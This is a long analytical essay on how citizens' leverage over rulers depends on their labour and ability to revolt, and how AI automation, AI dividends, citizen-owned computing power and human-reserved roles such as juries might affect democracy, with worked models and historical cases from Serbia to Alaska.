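Weingast and Fearon think elections help citizens act together against a ruler who cheats them. In Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), a ruler facing two groups of citizens can violate one group's rights and survive as long as the other does nothing. The ruler respects both groups' rights only if each group expects the other to resist a violation of either group's rights. A constitution helps by making clear what counts as a violation.

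In Fearon's model, a ruler divides public money among many citizens and keeps the rest. Each citizen sees only their own share. Protesting leaves a citizen worse off unless enough others join to remove the ruler. Suppose 300 protesters out of 1,000 citizens would be enough, and the ruler has cheated 600. None of the 600 knows how many others were cheated, and anyone who protests with only a few dozen others will suffer for it and gain nothing. So they all stay at home, and the ruler can keep everything.

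An election solves this problem in two ways. The count shows that 600 people want the ruler to go, and citizens know from the date when to act. If the ruler cancels the vote or refuses to leave, everyone sees it at the same moment and knows that everyone else has seen it. The ruler therefore has a reason to treat citizens well and to leave after losing. Elections also spare citizens some unnecessary revolts. Without elections, people who can't tell bad government from bad luck would have to rebel now and then to keep their rulers honest.

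The fall of Slobodan Milošević fits this account. In September 2000 the Serbian opposition used its own observers' counts to show that he had lost the presidential election. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal fuelled about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike, and on 5 October hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade. Most police did not fight them, and Milošević conceded the next day.

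In Venezuela the evidence was at least as clear, but the president stayed. After the election of July 2024, opposition volunteers published tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines, showing Edmundo González with about twice as many votes as President Nicolás Maduro. The security forces stayed loyal to Maduro and arrested around 2,000 people, and he began a new term in January 2025. The result was widely known, but the protesters could not remove him. If surveillance and automated policing raised the number of protesters needed from 300 to 900, the 600 cheated citizens in the example would be in the same position.

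In the published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), Fearon considers two further dangers. The first is that a losing party that controls the army may prefer to fight because it doubts the winners will keep any promise to compensate it. A realistic chance of winning later can persuade it to accept defeat, though voters then have somewhat less control over politicians. The second is subtle fraud, which leaves people unsure whether the ruler has cheated. Independent organisations can give a ruler reason to hold fair elections if they are able to measure and announce how unhappy people are. AI could help these organisations, for example by checking thousands of tally sheets overnight, but it could also help a government forge the sheets.

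### Belief in the right to rule

People may also obey election results because they think the winner has a right to govern. In 2000 Al Gore won about half a million more votes than George W. Bush but lost the American presidency after the Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida. He said he strongly disagreed with the decision but accepted it. If votes mattered only as a measure of each side's strength, Gore's side should have been readier to resist. But his party expected to win future elections, so self-interest could also explain his decision.

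Przeworski doubted in 1999 that legitimacy, the belief that a government has the right to rule, explained much. He knew of no evidence that taking part in a vote made people more willing to obey its result. In *Professor Przeworski*, a later interview by the European Center for Populism Studies, he called the possibility of choosing who governs an extraordinarily strong value. Even so, people may give it up for a party they like. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that few American voters would abandon their own party's candidate over undemocratic behaviour.

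Belief and self-interest can also weaken together. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023) applies Przeworski's argument to election denial in the United States. If one party calls every defeat fraud, a second party may fear that it will never win again once the first is in power. The second party then has less reason to follow the rules, which confirms its opponents' suspicions.

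Legitimacy probably matters most among the people who would have to carry out a coup. After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in 2022, he talked to the heads of the armed forces about ways to stay in power. The commanders of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to take part, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison. The commanders may have believed in the constitution or just expected the plan to fail. Either way, Bolsonaro needed their cooperation, and a president with obedient machines would not need it.

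### Why elites extended the vote

People need the vote before a ruler can obey or ignore their choice. Less than 10 per cent of British adults could vote before 1832 (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006). *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* argues that elites usually shared power because they feared strikes, riots and revolution, and because force was too expensive and people did not trust promises of better treatment.

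Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. A revolt by the poor always succeeds, but it destroys a share μ of the economy for good. The poor then divide what is left, so each of them gets

(1 − μ) × mean income ÷ the poor's share of the population.

The poor gain from a revolt if splitting what remains of the economy among themselves would give each of them more than they earn now. Suppose that mean income is 100, and that 90 per cent of people are poor and together earn half of all income, or 55.6 each. If a revolt destroyed 40 per cent of the economy, each poor person would get 60 ÷ 0.9 = 66.7, and so would gain. If it destroyed 60 per cent, each would get only 44.4, and so would lose. In general, the poor gain when the rich receive a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy.

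When poor people would gain from a revolt, the elite could try to prevent it by paying them. But the poor can organise a revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a depression or after a lost war, so, like wartime soldiers, they have little reason to believe the payments will last.

Suppose that the elite can transfer at most 20 a year to each poor person, that a revolt is possible this year and has a 10 per cent chance of being possible in any later year, and that people value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If the elite makes transfers only in years when a revolt is possible, they are worth as much as 3.8 every year. This raises a poor person's income to the equivalent of 59.4 a year, which is less than the 66.7 from a revolt. If the elite gives the poor the vote, the poor can tax the rich every year and have 75.6 each. They no longer want to revolt, and the elite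 keeps part of its wealth instead of losing everything.

If a revolt were possible more often, in nine years out of ten, transfers in those years would bring a poor person's income to the equivalent of 73.8. That would be enough for the elite to keep the peace without giving up power. In this model, people therefore gain the vote when they know their strength is temporary.

Fearon objects that this explains policies that favour the majority but not elections, because a dictator with the income of an ordinary voter would choose the same tax rate. But nobody could guarantee that such a dictator's interests would stay the same after a few years in power, which is one reason to prefer regular elections.

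### What automation does to the threat of revolt

Automation gives the poor more to gain from revolt. If wages collapsed and the poor received only 5 per cent of all income, a revolt that destroyed 60 per cent of the economy would still give them eight times as much, provided they took all of the remaining 40 per cent.

But the assumption that every revolt succeeds becomes less plausible as governments automate their police. The next table is based on the assumption that revolts can fail and that people whose revolt fails lose everything.

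| Poor's share of income | Share of the economy destroyed | Poor person's income now | Income after a successful revolt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 55.6 | 66.7 | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 55.6 | 44.4 | Revolt never pays |
| 5% | 60% | 5.6 | 44.4 | 12.5% |

People who have lost their wages would take much greater risks. If a revolt had a 20 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 8.9 to each of them on average, and the elite would have to raise their incomes by 3.3 to prevent it. If surveillance and armed machines reduced the chance to 1 per cent, a revolt would be worth 0.4, and the elite would not have to offer them anything.

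The owners of AI could also make a revolt less attractive without using force. If they could disable their systems remotely, rebels might capture data centres that no longer produced anything. If the poor receive 5 per cent of income, a revolt that destroyed more than 95 per cent of the economy would leave them worse off, even if they took everything that remained.

The order of events therefore matters a great deal. If wages fell before machines could control a crowd, elites would have strong reasons to make concessions, and people would have a short time to demand lasting ones. If automated policing came first, falling wages would anger people who could no longer threaten elites.

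Once people have the vote, the elite has to decide whether to take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson explain coups much as they explain extensions of the vote. Voters can offer to tax the rich less, but the rich may not trust them to keep their word once the danger of a coup has passed. High inequality makes a coup more tempting, and automation could make it more tempting still, while making resistance easier to defeat.

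### Evidence from past reforms

Revolutions in other countries are a useful test because a government can't cause them by mismanaging its own affairs. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used them to measure how threatened European governments felt between 1820 and 1938. They found robust evidence that the threat of revolution led to extensions of the vote, and some evidence that war did too. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a summary for Democratic Audit, they report that a revolution somewhere in Europe raised the odds of reform in neighbouring countries by 75 per cent. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year was 5 per cent, it would rise to about 8.4 per cent. The link was stronger between countries that were close together or spoke similar languages.

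But similar languages would also help ideas spread. News of a successful revolution might frighten a king, but it might also convince moderate reformers that change was possible. The comparison is better evidence that reforms followed unrest abroad than of why they did.

Earl Grey, prime minister when Britain passed the Reform Act of 1832, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (quoted by von Knebel from Acemoglu and Robinson). In 1830 and 1831, farm workers in southern and eastern England had burned barns and destroyed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. In a 2015 study of these Swing riots, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies with more riots within 10 kilometres elected more supporters of reform in 1831. The voters were a small and mostly prosperous minority, so this is good evidence that frightened people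 with power became more willing to share it.

Reform had causes besides fear. Aidt and Franck later studied the vote of 22 March 1831, when the House of Commons approved the Reform Bill's second reading by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful campaigning mattered a good deal and that some members supported reform because their areas would gain seats. Violence in towns also had some influence, unlike violence in the countryside.

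The Act also left out most of the people who had frightened Parliament. Afterwards only about one man in five in England and Wales could vote, and farm labourers could not. When the Chartists, a mass movement of working people, demanded votes for all men in 1839, 1842 and 1848, Parliament refused each time. In 1848 tens of thousands of special constables, many from the middle class that had gained the vote in 1832, turned out to guard London against the Chartists. The limited concession had given the elite new allies, and the owners of AI might try something similar by sharing their wealth only with engineers and officers.

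Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a weak test of whether people can revolt. The Serbian crowd in 2000 won mainly because it was large and the police did not stop it.

### Could democracy outlast the conditions that produced it?

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, predicts that widespread democracy probably won't last. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Ancient Greece also had a democratic period, which ended after a few hundred years. Garfinkel estimates about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than today. He has since said that he did not work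 this figure out rigorously.

Such a forecast depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Witch-hunting spread quickly in early modern Europe and then almost vanished, but Christianity and Islam have lasted well over a thousand years. Garfinkel's argument about automation is more informative. Landowners had good reason to fear democracy, because voters could divide up an estate without ruining it. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory would stop working if it were divided, and they gained something from public schools. If automation left most people living on state payments and a few on investments, redistribution would again be simple, and the rich would get nothing in return. Democracy might therefore be limited to the period between industrialisation and full automation.

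Von Knebel adds that democracies may lose the advantages that helped them compete with dictatorships. The Soviet Union's planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, but AI might do this for a future dictator. Democracies have also tended to win wars, partly because they had better technology and more motivated soldiers. If AI did most of the research and fighting, neither advantage would be secure.

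In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) is more optimistic about rich countries. He argues that people accept elections when losing would do them little harm. Economic growth helps, because a tax hurts a rich person less as incomes rise. Assets that can move abroad also help, because their owners can escape a government they dislike. Boix expects AI to make assets more mobile, whereas von Knebel fears that it may tie wealth to one place, as oil does. They may both be right, since a company can copy a model to another country in hours but can't move a data centre or a power station.

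Boix also expects elections to help democracy correct itself. If automation harms many voters, politicians who want to stay in office have to respond with retraining, transfers or limits on the technology. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that voters who feel shut out of an AI boom may stop it altogether. They could do so while governments still obey elections, which puts them in a better position than the English farm workers who broke threshing machines.

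This repair works only if politicians answer to voters rather than donors. According to Boix, the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that heavy investment in computing has given technology companies a stronger interest in influencing their regulators.

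Bell and Korinek's *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) describes a vicious circle in which inequality weakens democracy and weaker democracy increases inequality. The danger depends on how strong this feedback is. Suppose that AI raises inequality by 10 points, and that each increase weakens democracy enough to cause a further increase half as large. The further increases of 5, 2.5 and so on would shrink until the total rise levelled off at 20 points. If each increase were larger than the one before, inequality would keep growing until something else stopped it. Nobody has measured the feedback well enough to know which is more likely. Bell and Korinek recommend publicly funding election campaigns and letting citizens allocate part of public budgets, which would weaken the feedback in either case.

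### How long established democracies last

The best reason for optimism is that democracies in rich countries have survived. Przeworski reports that a democracy with income per person below $1,000, in 1985 dollars, could expect to last about eight years, and one with between $1,001 and $2,000 about eighteen. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when its income per person was $6,055. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500, in 1996 dollars, and none in a country above $10,000.

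These figures are somewhat dated. Turkey is now well above both thresholds, even after adjusting for inflation, yet its government has taken control of much of the press and the courts, and in March 2025 it jailed the mayor of Istanbul, the opposition's leading candidate for president. Von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who found that wealth helps prevent democracies from starting to decline but does not save them once they have started. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided a breakdown.

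It is also unclear why wealth protects democracy. Boix gives two reasons to doubt that high incomes simply reflect the low inequality of the twentieth century. Rich countries have nearly eliminated the extreme poverty that once caused revolts, and a recent study of all independent states since 1900 found that inequality did little harm to democracy where incomes were high. But nearly all of these countries became rich through the work of their own people, so governments needed the people's taxes and labour. The oil states, which are mostly undemocratic, are almost the only examples of wealth without that need. The record therefore gives good reason to expect rich democracies to survive a moderate wave of automation, but it is a much weaker guide to full automation.

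### Voters who don't work

Pensioners have no work to withhold, so they are strong evidence that people can keep their influence after employers stop needing them. In July 2024 the British government announced it would stop paying a winter fuel allowance to about ten million pensioners. The government's popularity fell, the governing party did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the payment to about nine million of them.

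Older Americans owe their political influence partly to Social Security, the public pension scheme, and not only to their past work. Andrea Campbell showed in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that they were once less politically active than people of working age. As Social Security grew, it gave them money, free time and a benefit to defend, and they became the most active age group. People who lived on a payment from AI companies' profits might organise to protect it in the same way.

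But votes may not explain all of the generosity. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent no more on pensions than otherwise similar dictatorships. Workers in any country have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have their own reasons to support pensions. When the Russian government proposed in 2018 to raise women's pension age from 55 to 63, protests and a fall in President Putin's popularity led it to settle for 60. Few owners of AI companies would expect to need a basic income, so most would lack this personal reason to support one.

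The British pensioners also won because ministers expected to leave office if they lost the next election. If nearly everyone lived on state payments, voters could put the same pressure on ministers, as long as a defeated government still had to leave office. In Serbia and Brazil, miners, police officers and generals helped make the losers leave, and the losers needed people to do all of those jobs.

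## Paying citizens the income from AI and taxing it back

If AI did most of the work, people might live much as pensioners do now, on shares in companies or a regular payment from the state. That could keep them comfortable, but it would give them influence only if they could withhold something the people in power needed.

### If wages disappear but property remains

Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own capital and receive its income after wages vanished. He sees no reason why competition would force owners to let AI systems keep money, since an owner can leave an AI to run a business unsupervised and still take the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could add computers so quickly that those wages might fall to little more than the cost of running the machines. Humans would still have most of the money, so companies would keep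 making what humans wanted to buy.

Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people would own this capital. About six in ten American adults own some shares, mostly through retirement accounts, but in 2025 the richest tenth of households held nearly nine-tenths of the total value and the poorer half about 1 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, cites an official survey of income from interest, dividends, rent and other property. In 2024 the highest-income fifth of households received an average of about 10,200 dollars, and the middle fifth about 1,300. A middle-income household's property income would have to grow forty-fold to reach 52,000 dollars a year.

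Most people who do own shares have almost no control over the companies. An employee whose pension is in an index fund has a tiny stake in hundreds of companies, but the fund's manager usually casts the votes. At Meta, other shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who owns about 13 per cent of the company but has about 60 per cent of the votes. A worker who resigns deprives the company of their labour, but when a small shareholder sells in protest, another investor buys the shares and the company carries on as before.

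Owners also need the state to uphold their rights. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in October 2003, and by the end of 2004 the state had taken over his oil company's main production unit. Small owners can lose their property too. In 2010 the Hungarian government told about three million members of private pension funds to move their savings to the state or give up much of their claim to a state pension. About 97 per cent moved their savings. The governing party kept its large majority at the next election, though under electoral rules it had rewritten.

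Governments have a practical reason to avoid such seizures, because they need people to keep saving and investing. That reason would weaken if AI companies could pay for their own growth. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, goes further, arguing that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer depended on workers. He also thinks a few AI companies might absorb much of the energy and transport industries, and could then punish a country by cutting off its access to their systems. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic. Such concentration depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading companies.

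### Would owners pay people to be customers?

The owners of AI might still want people to have money to spend. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models an economy in which AI has replaced all skilled workers, so everyone earns the same low wage. People buy goods in order of need, one of each, until their money runs out. These owners control policy and can tax their own profits to give everyone a basic income.

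Suppose that each good sells for 10 and costs 5 to make, and that everyone earns 100. Without a tax, people buy the first ten goods. The company that makes the eighth good already sells to everyone, so it wants no tax. The company that makes the twelfth good sells nothing, so it would like a tax of 33 per cent on profits. People would then buy twelve goods, which would yield a profit of 60 per person. The tax would raise 20 of this, and once that was paid out to citizens, each would have 120 to spend, just enough to buy all twelve goods. A higher tax would only reduce that company's profit.

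If one owner decides, the basic income depends on what that owner sells. If owners compete for influence by rewarding politicians, and politicians set the tax in the same way, the makers of necessities outbid the others and there is no basic income.

The payments give people a little leverage as customers, but only if owners make their profits from mass markets. An owner who mainly wanted more data centres or a larger army would have little reason to keep giving the public money. Each owner gains from the tax only because other owners pay most of it. A company that gave its own customers 10 to buy something that cost 5 to make would get the 10 back but lose the 5 it spent making the product.

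### The oil-to-cash proposal

If owners have little reason to share the income voluntarily, the law could give it to citizens and make the government ask for some of it back. Economists first worked this out for oil. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed in 2003 that Nigeria pay its oil revenue directly to its citizens. Moss (2011), in *Oil to Cash*, written for the Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, recommended a similar scheme for new producers such as Ghana and Uganda. It has four steps:

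1. The government and the oil companies publish what the companies have paid, so that citizens can check the total.
2. The government pays the money to everyone in equal amounts, without conditions, through bank accounts or mobile phones.
3. It taxes these payments like any other income.
4. It has to convince citizens that public services are worth the tax.

Moss thinks the third step, taxing back some of the money paid out, may bring the greatest benefit despite looking wasteful, because it would restore the tax bargain that oil money breaks. Citizens would also notice at once if their payment fell, while few notice when money disappears from a government account.

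Moss contrasts this with Chad, where the World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline on condition that most of the revenue went to development. Once the pipeline had its financing, Chad repaid the Bank's loans and its parliament repealed the law reserving the revenue for development, which freed the money for the army and the president's office. No influential group of Chadians had anything to lose from the repeal. An equal payment to everyone would create such a group, and Moss suggests also protecting the rules in the constitution.

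Politicians have had little enthusiasm for the idea because it would take away money they can use to reward supporters. Moss therefore thinks it has the best chance in countries where oil money has not yet arrived and nobody depends on it. The same reasoning would favour setting up a scheme for AI income before that income is large.

### What citizens could refuse to pay

Suppose a country has 10 million adults and its government receives 200 billion a year from AI companies. It pays each adult 20,000 and taxes the payment at 40 per cent, so each adult keeps 12,000 and the government has 80 billion to spend. Everyone would end up with the same money if the government simply kept 80 billion and paid each adult 12,000, but then it would not have to ask citizens for its share.

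If a quarter of the adults refuse to pay the tax, the government loses 2.5 million × 8,000 = 20 billion. But it can stop paying these people their 20,000 each, which would save it 50 billion and leave it 30 billion better off than before the protest.

| Source of a person's income | Government's revenue if the person cooperates | If the person refuses | After the government stops the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
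| Wage of 20,000 | 8,000 | 0 | Still 0, because the work has stopped |
| AI dividend of 20,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

When workers stop working, the government loses the income it was taxing. People who live on a dividend from AI can't withhold income this way, because the AI earns the money whether or not they cooperate. The money reaches them only because a rule sends it there, so taxing it back makes the government depend on them legally but not in practice. In the formula from the first section, R, the cost of replacing these taxpayers, is the cost of changing the rule.

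Taking this income back could still be politically risky. Ten million people who each stood to lose 12,000 a year would alarm any politician facing an election. Lawmakers could increase the risk by having AI companies pay citizens directly, so that the money never entered the treasury, and by making the tax lapse every year unless parliament renewed it. A government that wanted more money would then have to act openly to get it. These measures help voters see what is happening and give them a strong reason to act, but the leverage still comes from their votes, so a government that could ignore an election could ignore these rules too.

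### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can't spend the principal without another amendment, but it can spend what the fund earns.

The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) describes how the law calculates the Permanent Fund dividend. The state takes 21 per cent of the fund's total net income over the past five years and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned 5 billion dollars every year, the five-year total would be 25 billion. Half of 21 per cent of that is about 2.6 billion, which would give 600,000 people nearly 4,400 dollars each.

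Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, also wanted to tax it back. In a passage quoted by Moss, he proposed giving Alaskans shares and letting them decide which services they wanted enough to "permit government to recoup those shares in taxes". But Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has never restored it. It has no state sales tax either, so the dividend and public services draw on the same money.

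For years the dividend seemed politically impossible to cut. In 1999 the governor and most legislators supported a plan to use some of the fund's earnings for public services and pay smaller dividends. About 82 per cent of voters rejected it in a non-binding ballot, according to Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. Moss cites a 2002 assessment that most Alaskan politicians thought it "political suicide" to suggest anything that might reduce the dividend.

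Then the price of oil collapsed. In 2016 the legislature set aside $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but it never held a vote. Each resident received $1,022. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the money to go to residents automatically. The court ruled against them in August 2017. It held that the constitution protects the money going into the fund, but that the legislature must approve each year's dividend and the governor can veto it. Politicians could therefore disregard the formula, although it stayed in the law.

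Voters did react. Walker dropped out of the 2018 election shortly before polling day, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends under the formula. Anchorage Daily News' *Dunleavy on track to become next governor of Alaska* (2018) reports that both remaining candidates had tried to use public resentment at the cuts. Dunleavy asked the legislature for full payment in 2019, but legislators kept setting the amount themselves. In 2022, when oil prices were high and Dunleavy was up for re-election, they approved $3,284, including a payment towards energy costs, up from $1,114 the year before. Walker ran against Dunleavy again and lost, and he told PBS he thought the money had helped his opponent. Chilkat Valley News notes that since 2020 dividends have been larger in election years. Alaskans can evidently get more money from politicians facing election, but they haven't been able to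 make them follow the formula.

By 2026 the fund was worth 91.9 billion dollars and supplied about two-thirds of the revenue the state could spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). That April the state House cut the dividend in its budget from about 3,800 dollars to 1,500, as KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports. Nearly 600,000 residents eventually got 1,000 dollars, plus 200 for energy costs. The cut from 3,800 to 1,000 dollars came to about 1.7 billion across the state. It had the same effect as a tax of 2,800 dollars on every resident, rich or poor, except that nobody had to collect it and nobody could refuse to pay. If Alaska had taxed the dividend as Hammond wanted, legislators who needed money would have had to raise the tax openly, and they could have taken more from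 the rich.

In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend in exchange for a final payment of 10,000 dollars (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). He was not among the four candidates in November. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won with 50.8 per cent of the vote. *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff* (Bickerton, 2026) links that year's Democratic victories to the cost of living and the war in Iran, so the result is weak evidence of what Alaskans think about the dividend.

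### Norway's fund and Iran's cash

Norway's oil fund pays no individual dividend, and Norwegians can't claim a personal share of it. The finance ministry holds the fund for the public, the central bank manages it, and parliament decides how much to spend. Without a dividend, Norway avoids a yearly argument about how large it should be, but nobody's bank balance would fall if a government took a little too much from the fund. The fund gives Norwegians no leverage beyond what they already have from their taxes and votes.

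Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including large stakes in American technology companies. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the ethical rules under which the fund sells shares, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force it to sell some of those stakes. An investor that relies on a few companies for much of its return can't easily threaten to sell their shares. If a national fund depended on AI profits, the government might likewise become more protective of AI companies.

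Iran paid individuals cash in place of cheap fuel and bread. In December 2010 the government raised the prices of petrol, diesel and other subsidised goods several-fold and began paying most of the population 455,000 rials a month, then worth about 45 dollars. It had deposited the first payments in advance and let people withdraw them when prices rose, and there was little protest. In 2014 the government asked better-off families to give up the payment voluntarily, but about 95 per cent of the population applied to keep it.

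Iranians kept receiving the payment, but the government left it at 455,000 rials, and by early 2018 inflation had cut its purchasing power by about 70 per cent. Iran's leaders did not need a veto or a court ruling for this. People did protest in November 2019, when the government raised petrol prices again and promised new payments, and the security forces killed hundreds of them. An AI dividend would need to rise with prices or, better, with the income of the AI companies, because a fixed sum could also leave people with a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy.

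### Proposals for sharing AI's income

Some governments have started to buy stakes in the industry. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chip manufacturer Intel for 8.9 billion dollars, most of which it had already promised the company in grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A later government could sell the shares or use the profits as it liked, and citizens have no claim on them except through elections.

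A citizen fund would promise the public some of the return from AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in growth from AI. In March 2025 Lee Jae-myung, who became South Korea's president that June, imagined a Korean company as successful as the American chip designer Nvidia and 30 per cent owned by the public. He suggested that the country might then depend less on taxes. Many voters would like that, but Moss wanted governments to depend more on taxes.

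Individually owned shares are harder to take away quietly. Under a law of July 2025, the American government puts 1,000 dollars into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The account belongs to the child and holds funds that track American stocks. At 7 per cent a year, the 1,000 dollars would grow to about 3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, so the accounts would have to be far larger to replace wages.

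People can also sell what they own. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of Russian industry. By contrast, a 1971 American law gave about 80,000 Alaska Natives shares in new corporations that received land and money, but barred them from selling the shares for twenty years. Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and Alaska Natives still own the corporations. A scheme for AI shares would probably need a similar rule, at least while people were losing their wages and had the most reason to sell.

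Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power instead of money. People could use their share, sell it or give it away.

| Proposal | Who holds the asset | Who can revoke it | What citizens could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stake in a company | The government | The government, by selling the shares or keeping the profits | Their votes in elections |
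| Citizen fund with a dividend | A public fund | The legislature, by changing the rules or the yearly payment | Votes, and tax on the dividend until the government deducts it in advance |
| Individual company shares | Each citizen, usually through an investment fund | The legislature, by taxing or seizing them; the citizen, by selling | Shareholder votes, if the law lets citizens cast them |
| Individual computing power | A data centre, on each citizen's behalf | Whoever runs or controls the data centre | The computing power itself, if the operator obeys |

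Computing power differs from the other assets because companies and governments would need it to get work done. Suppose that citizens own 40 per cent of a country's computing power, and half of them refuse to rent theirs to the army. The army could then rent only 80 per cent of the total. If it needed 90 per cent for a war, the refusal would leave it short of computing power, whereas a protest by shareholders would not.

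Citizens would find this power hard to use. Most would probably let a broker rent out their share to the highest bidder, leaving the choice to the broker. The army could also build its own data centres. Above all, the chips would sit in a building controlled by a separate operator. The operator could ignore a refusal, and citizens would then need a judge to rule against the operator and police to enforce the ruling. Engineers might design the chips to run only with a digital key held by their owner, which would make a refusal harder to override until the operator replaced the chips.

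## Reserving public roles for humans by law

A law can keep people necessary by allowing only humans to do a job. Most countries already have such rules for legislators, judges, jurors and ministers, though lawmakers wrote them without considering machines. If machines could do this work, these would become reserved roles, meaning positions or decisions that the law reserves for humans. Such roles make institutions legally dependent on people, but they give people leverage only if the person in the role can refuse, as a juror can.

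### What jurors can do

In 1670 a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of holding an unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up for two nights without food and fined them when they would not change their verdict. One of them, Edward Bushel, went to prison rather than pay, and the chief justice ruled that a court can't punish jurors for their verdict. Since then, an English government has been able to win a conviction from a jury only with the agreement of people it can't punish for refusing.

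Jurors have used this freedom against laws they thought too harsh. In the eighteenth century, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, so juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings. In Boston in the 1850s, prosecutors failed to convict anyone for helping Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped from slavery, flee to Canada. In 1985 a London jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, although the judge's directions left him almost no defence. Parliament rewrote the secrecy law four years later, so the acquittal did not constrain the government for long.

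Juries do well on the four tests of leverage. The law rules out a substitute, the duty falls on the whole adult population, jurors decide together in private, and nobody may force their verdict. The next table shows how much the numbers matter, assuming that a given share of adults would never convict under a particular law, that the court picks jurors at random, and that no juror gives in to the others.

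| Share of adults who would refuse | Chance that one randomly chosen judge refuses | Chance that a jury of 12 can't convict, if all must agree | The same, if 10 votes are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 99% | 75% |

American juries must be unanimous, but since 1967 English judges have been able to accept a verdict backed by ten of the twelve jurors. Requiring unanimity lets a small minority obstruct a law, whereas the English rule mainly helps people whose objection is widely shared. Prosecutors can usually retry a case if the jury fails to agree, but a law that a third of the population rejects would be very hard to enforce in either country.

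A jury's verdict can depend heavily on who sits on it. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy, and the men later admitted to a magazine that they had killed him. The county chose jurors from its registered voters and had kept Black residents off the register, so they could not serve.

Juries are also slow and expensive, so governments look for ways to avoid using them. Only about 2 per cent of defendants in American federal courts go to trial, because most plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence. In December 2025 the British government proposed that judges sitting alone try most defendants facing three years in prison or less, because nearly 80,000 cases were waiting. A machine that could reach a sound verdict in a minute would make the argument for avoiding juries much stronger.

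### What existing laws require

Few laws protect other human decisions as firmly. European Union data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly agreed, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice. Britain loosened its version of the law in 2025 and now allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can challenge them and ask for a human to intervene.

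The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and the courts, to design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, reject their output and stop them. For most uses of remote facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027. By May 2026 the EU had reached a political agreement to modify and simplify the Act, according to the law firm Orrick's guide to AI legislation, *AI Law Center* (2026).

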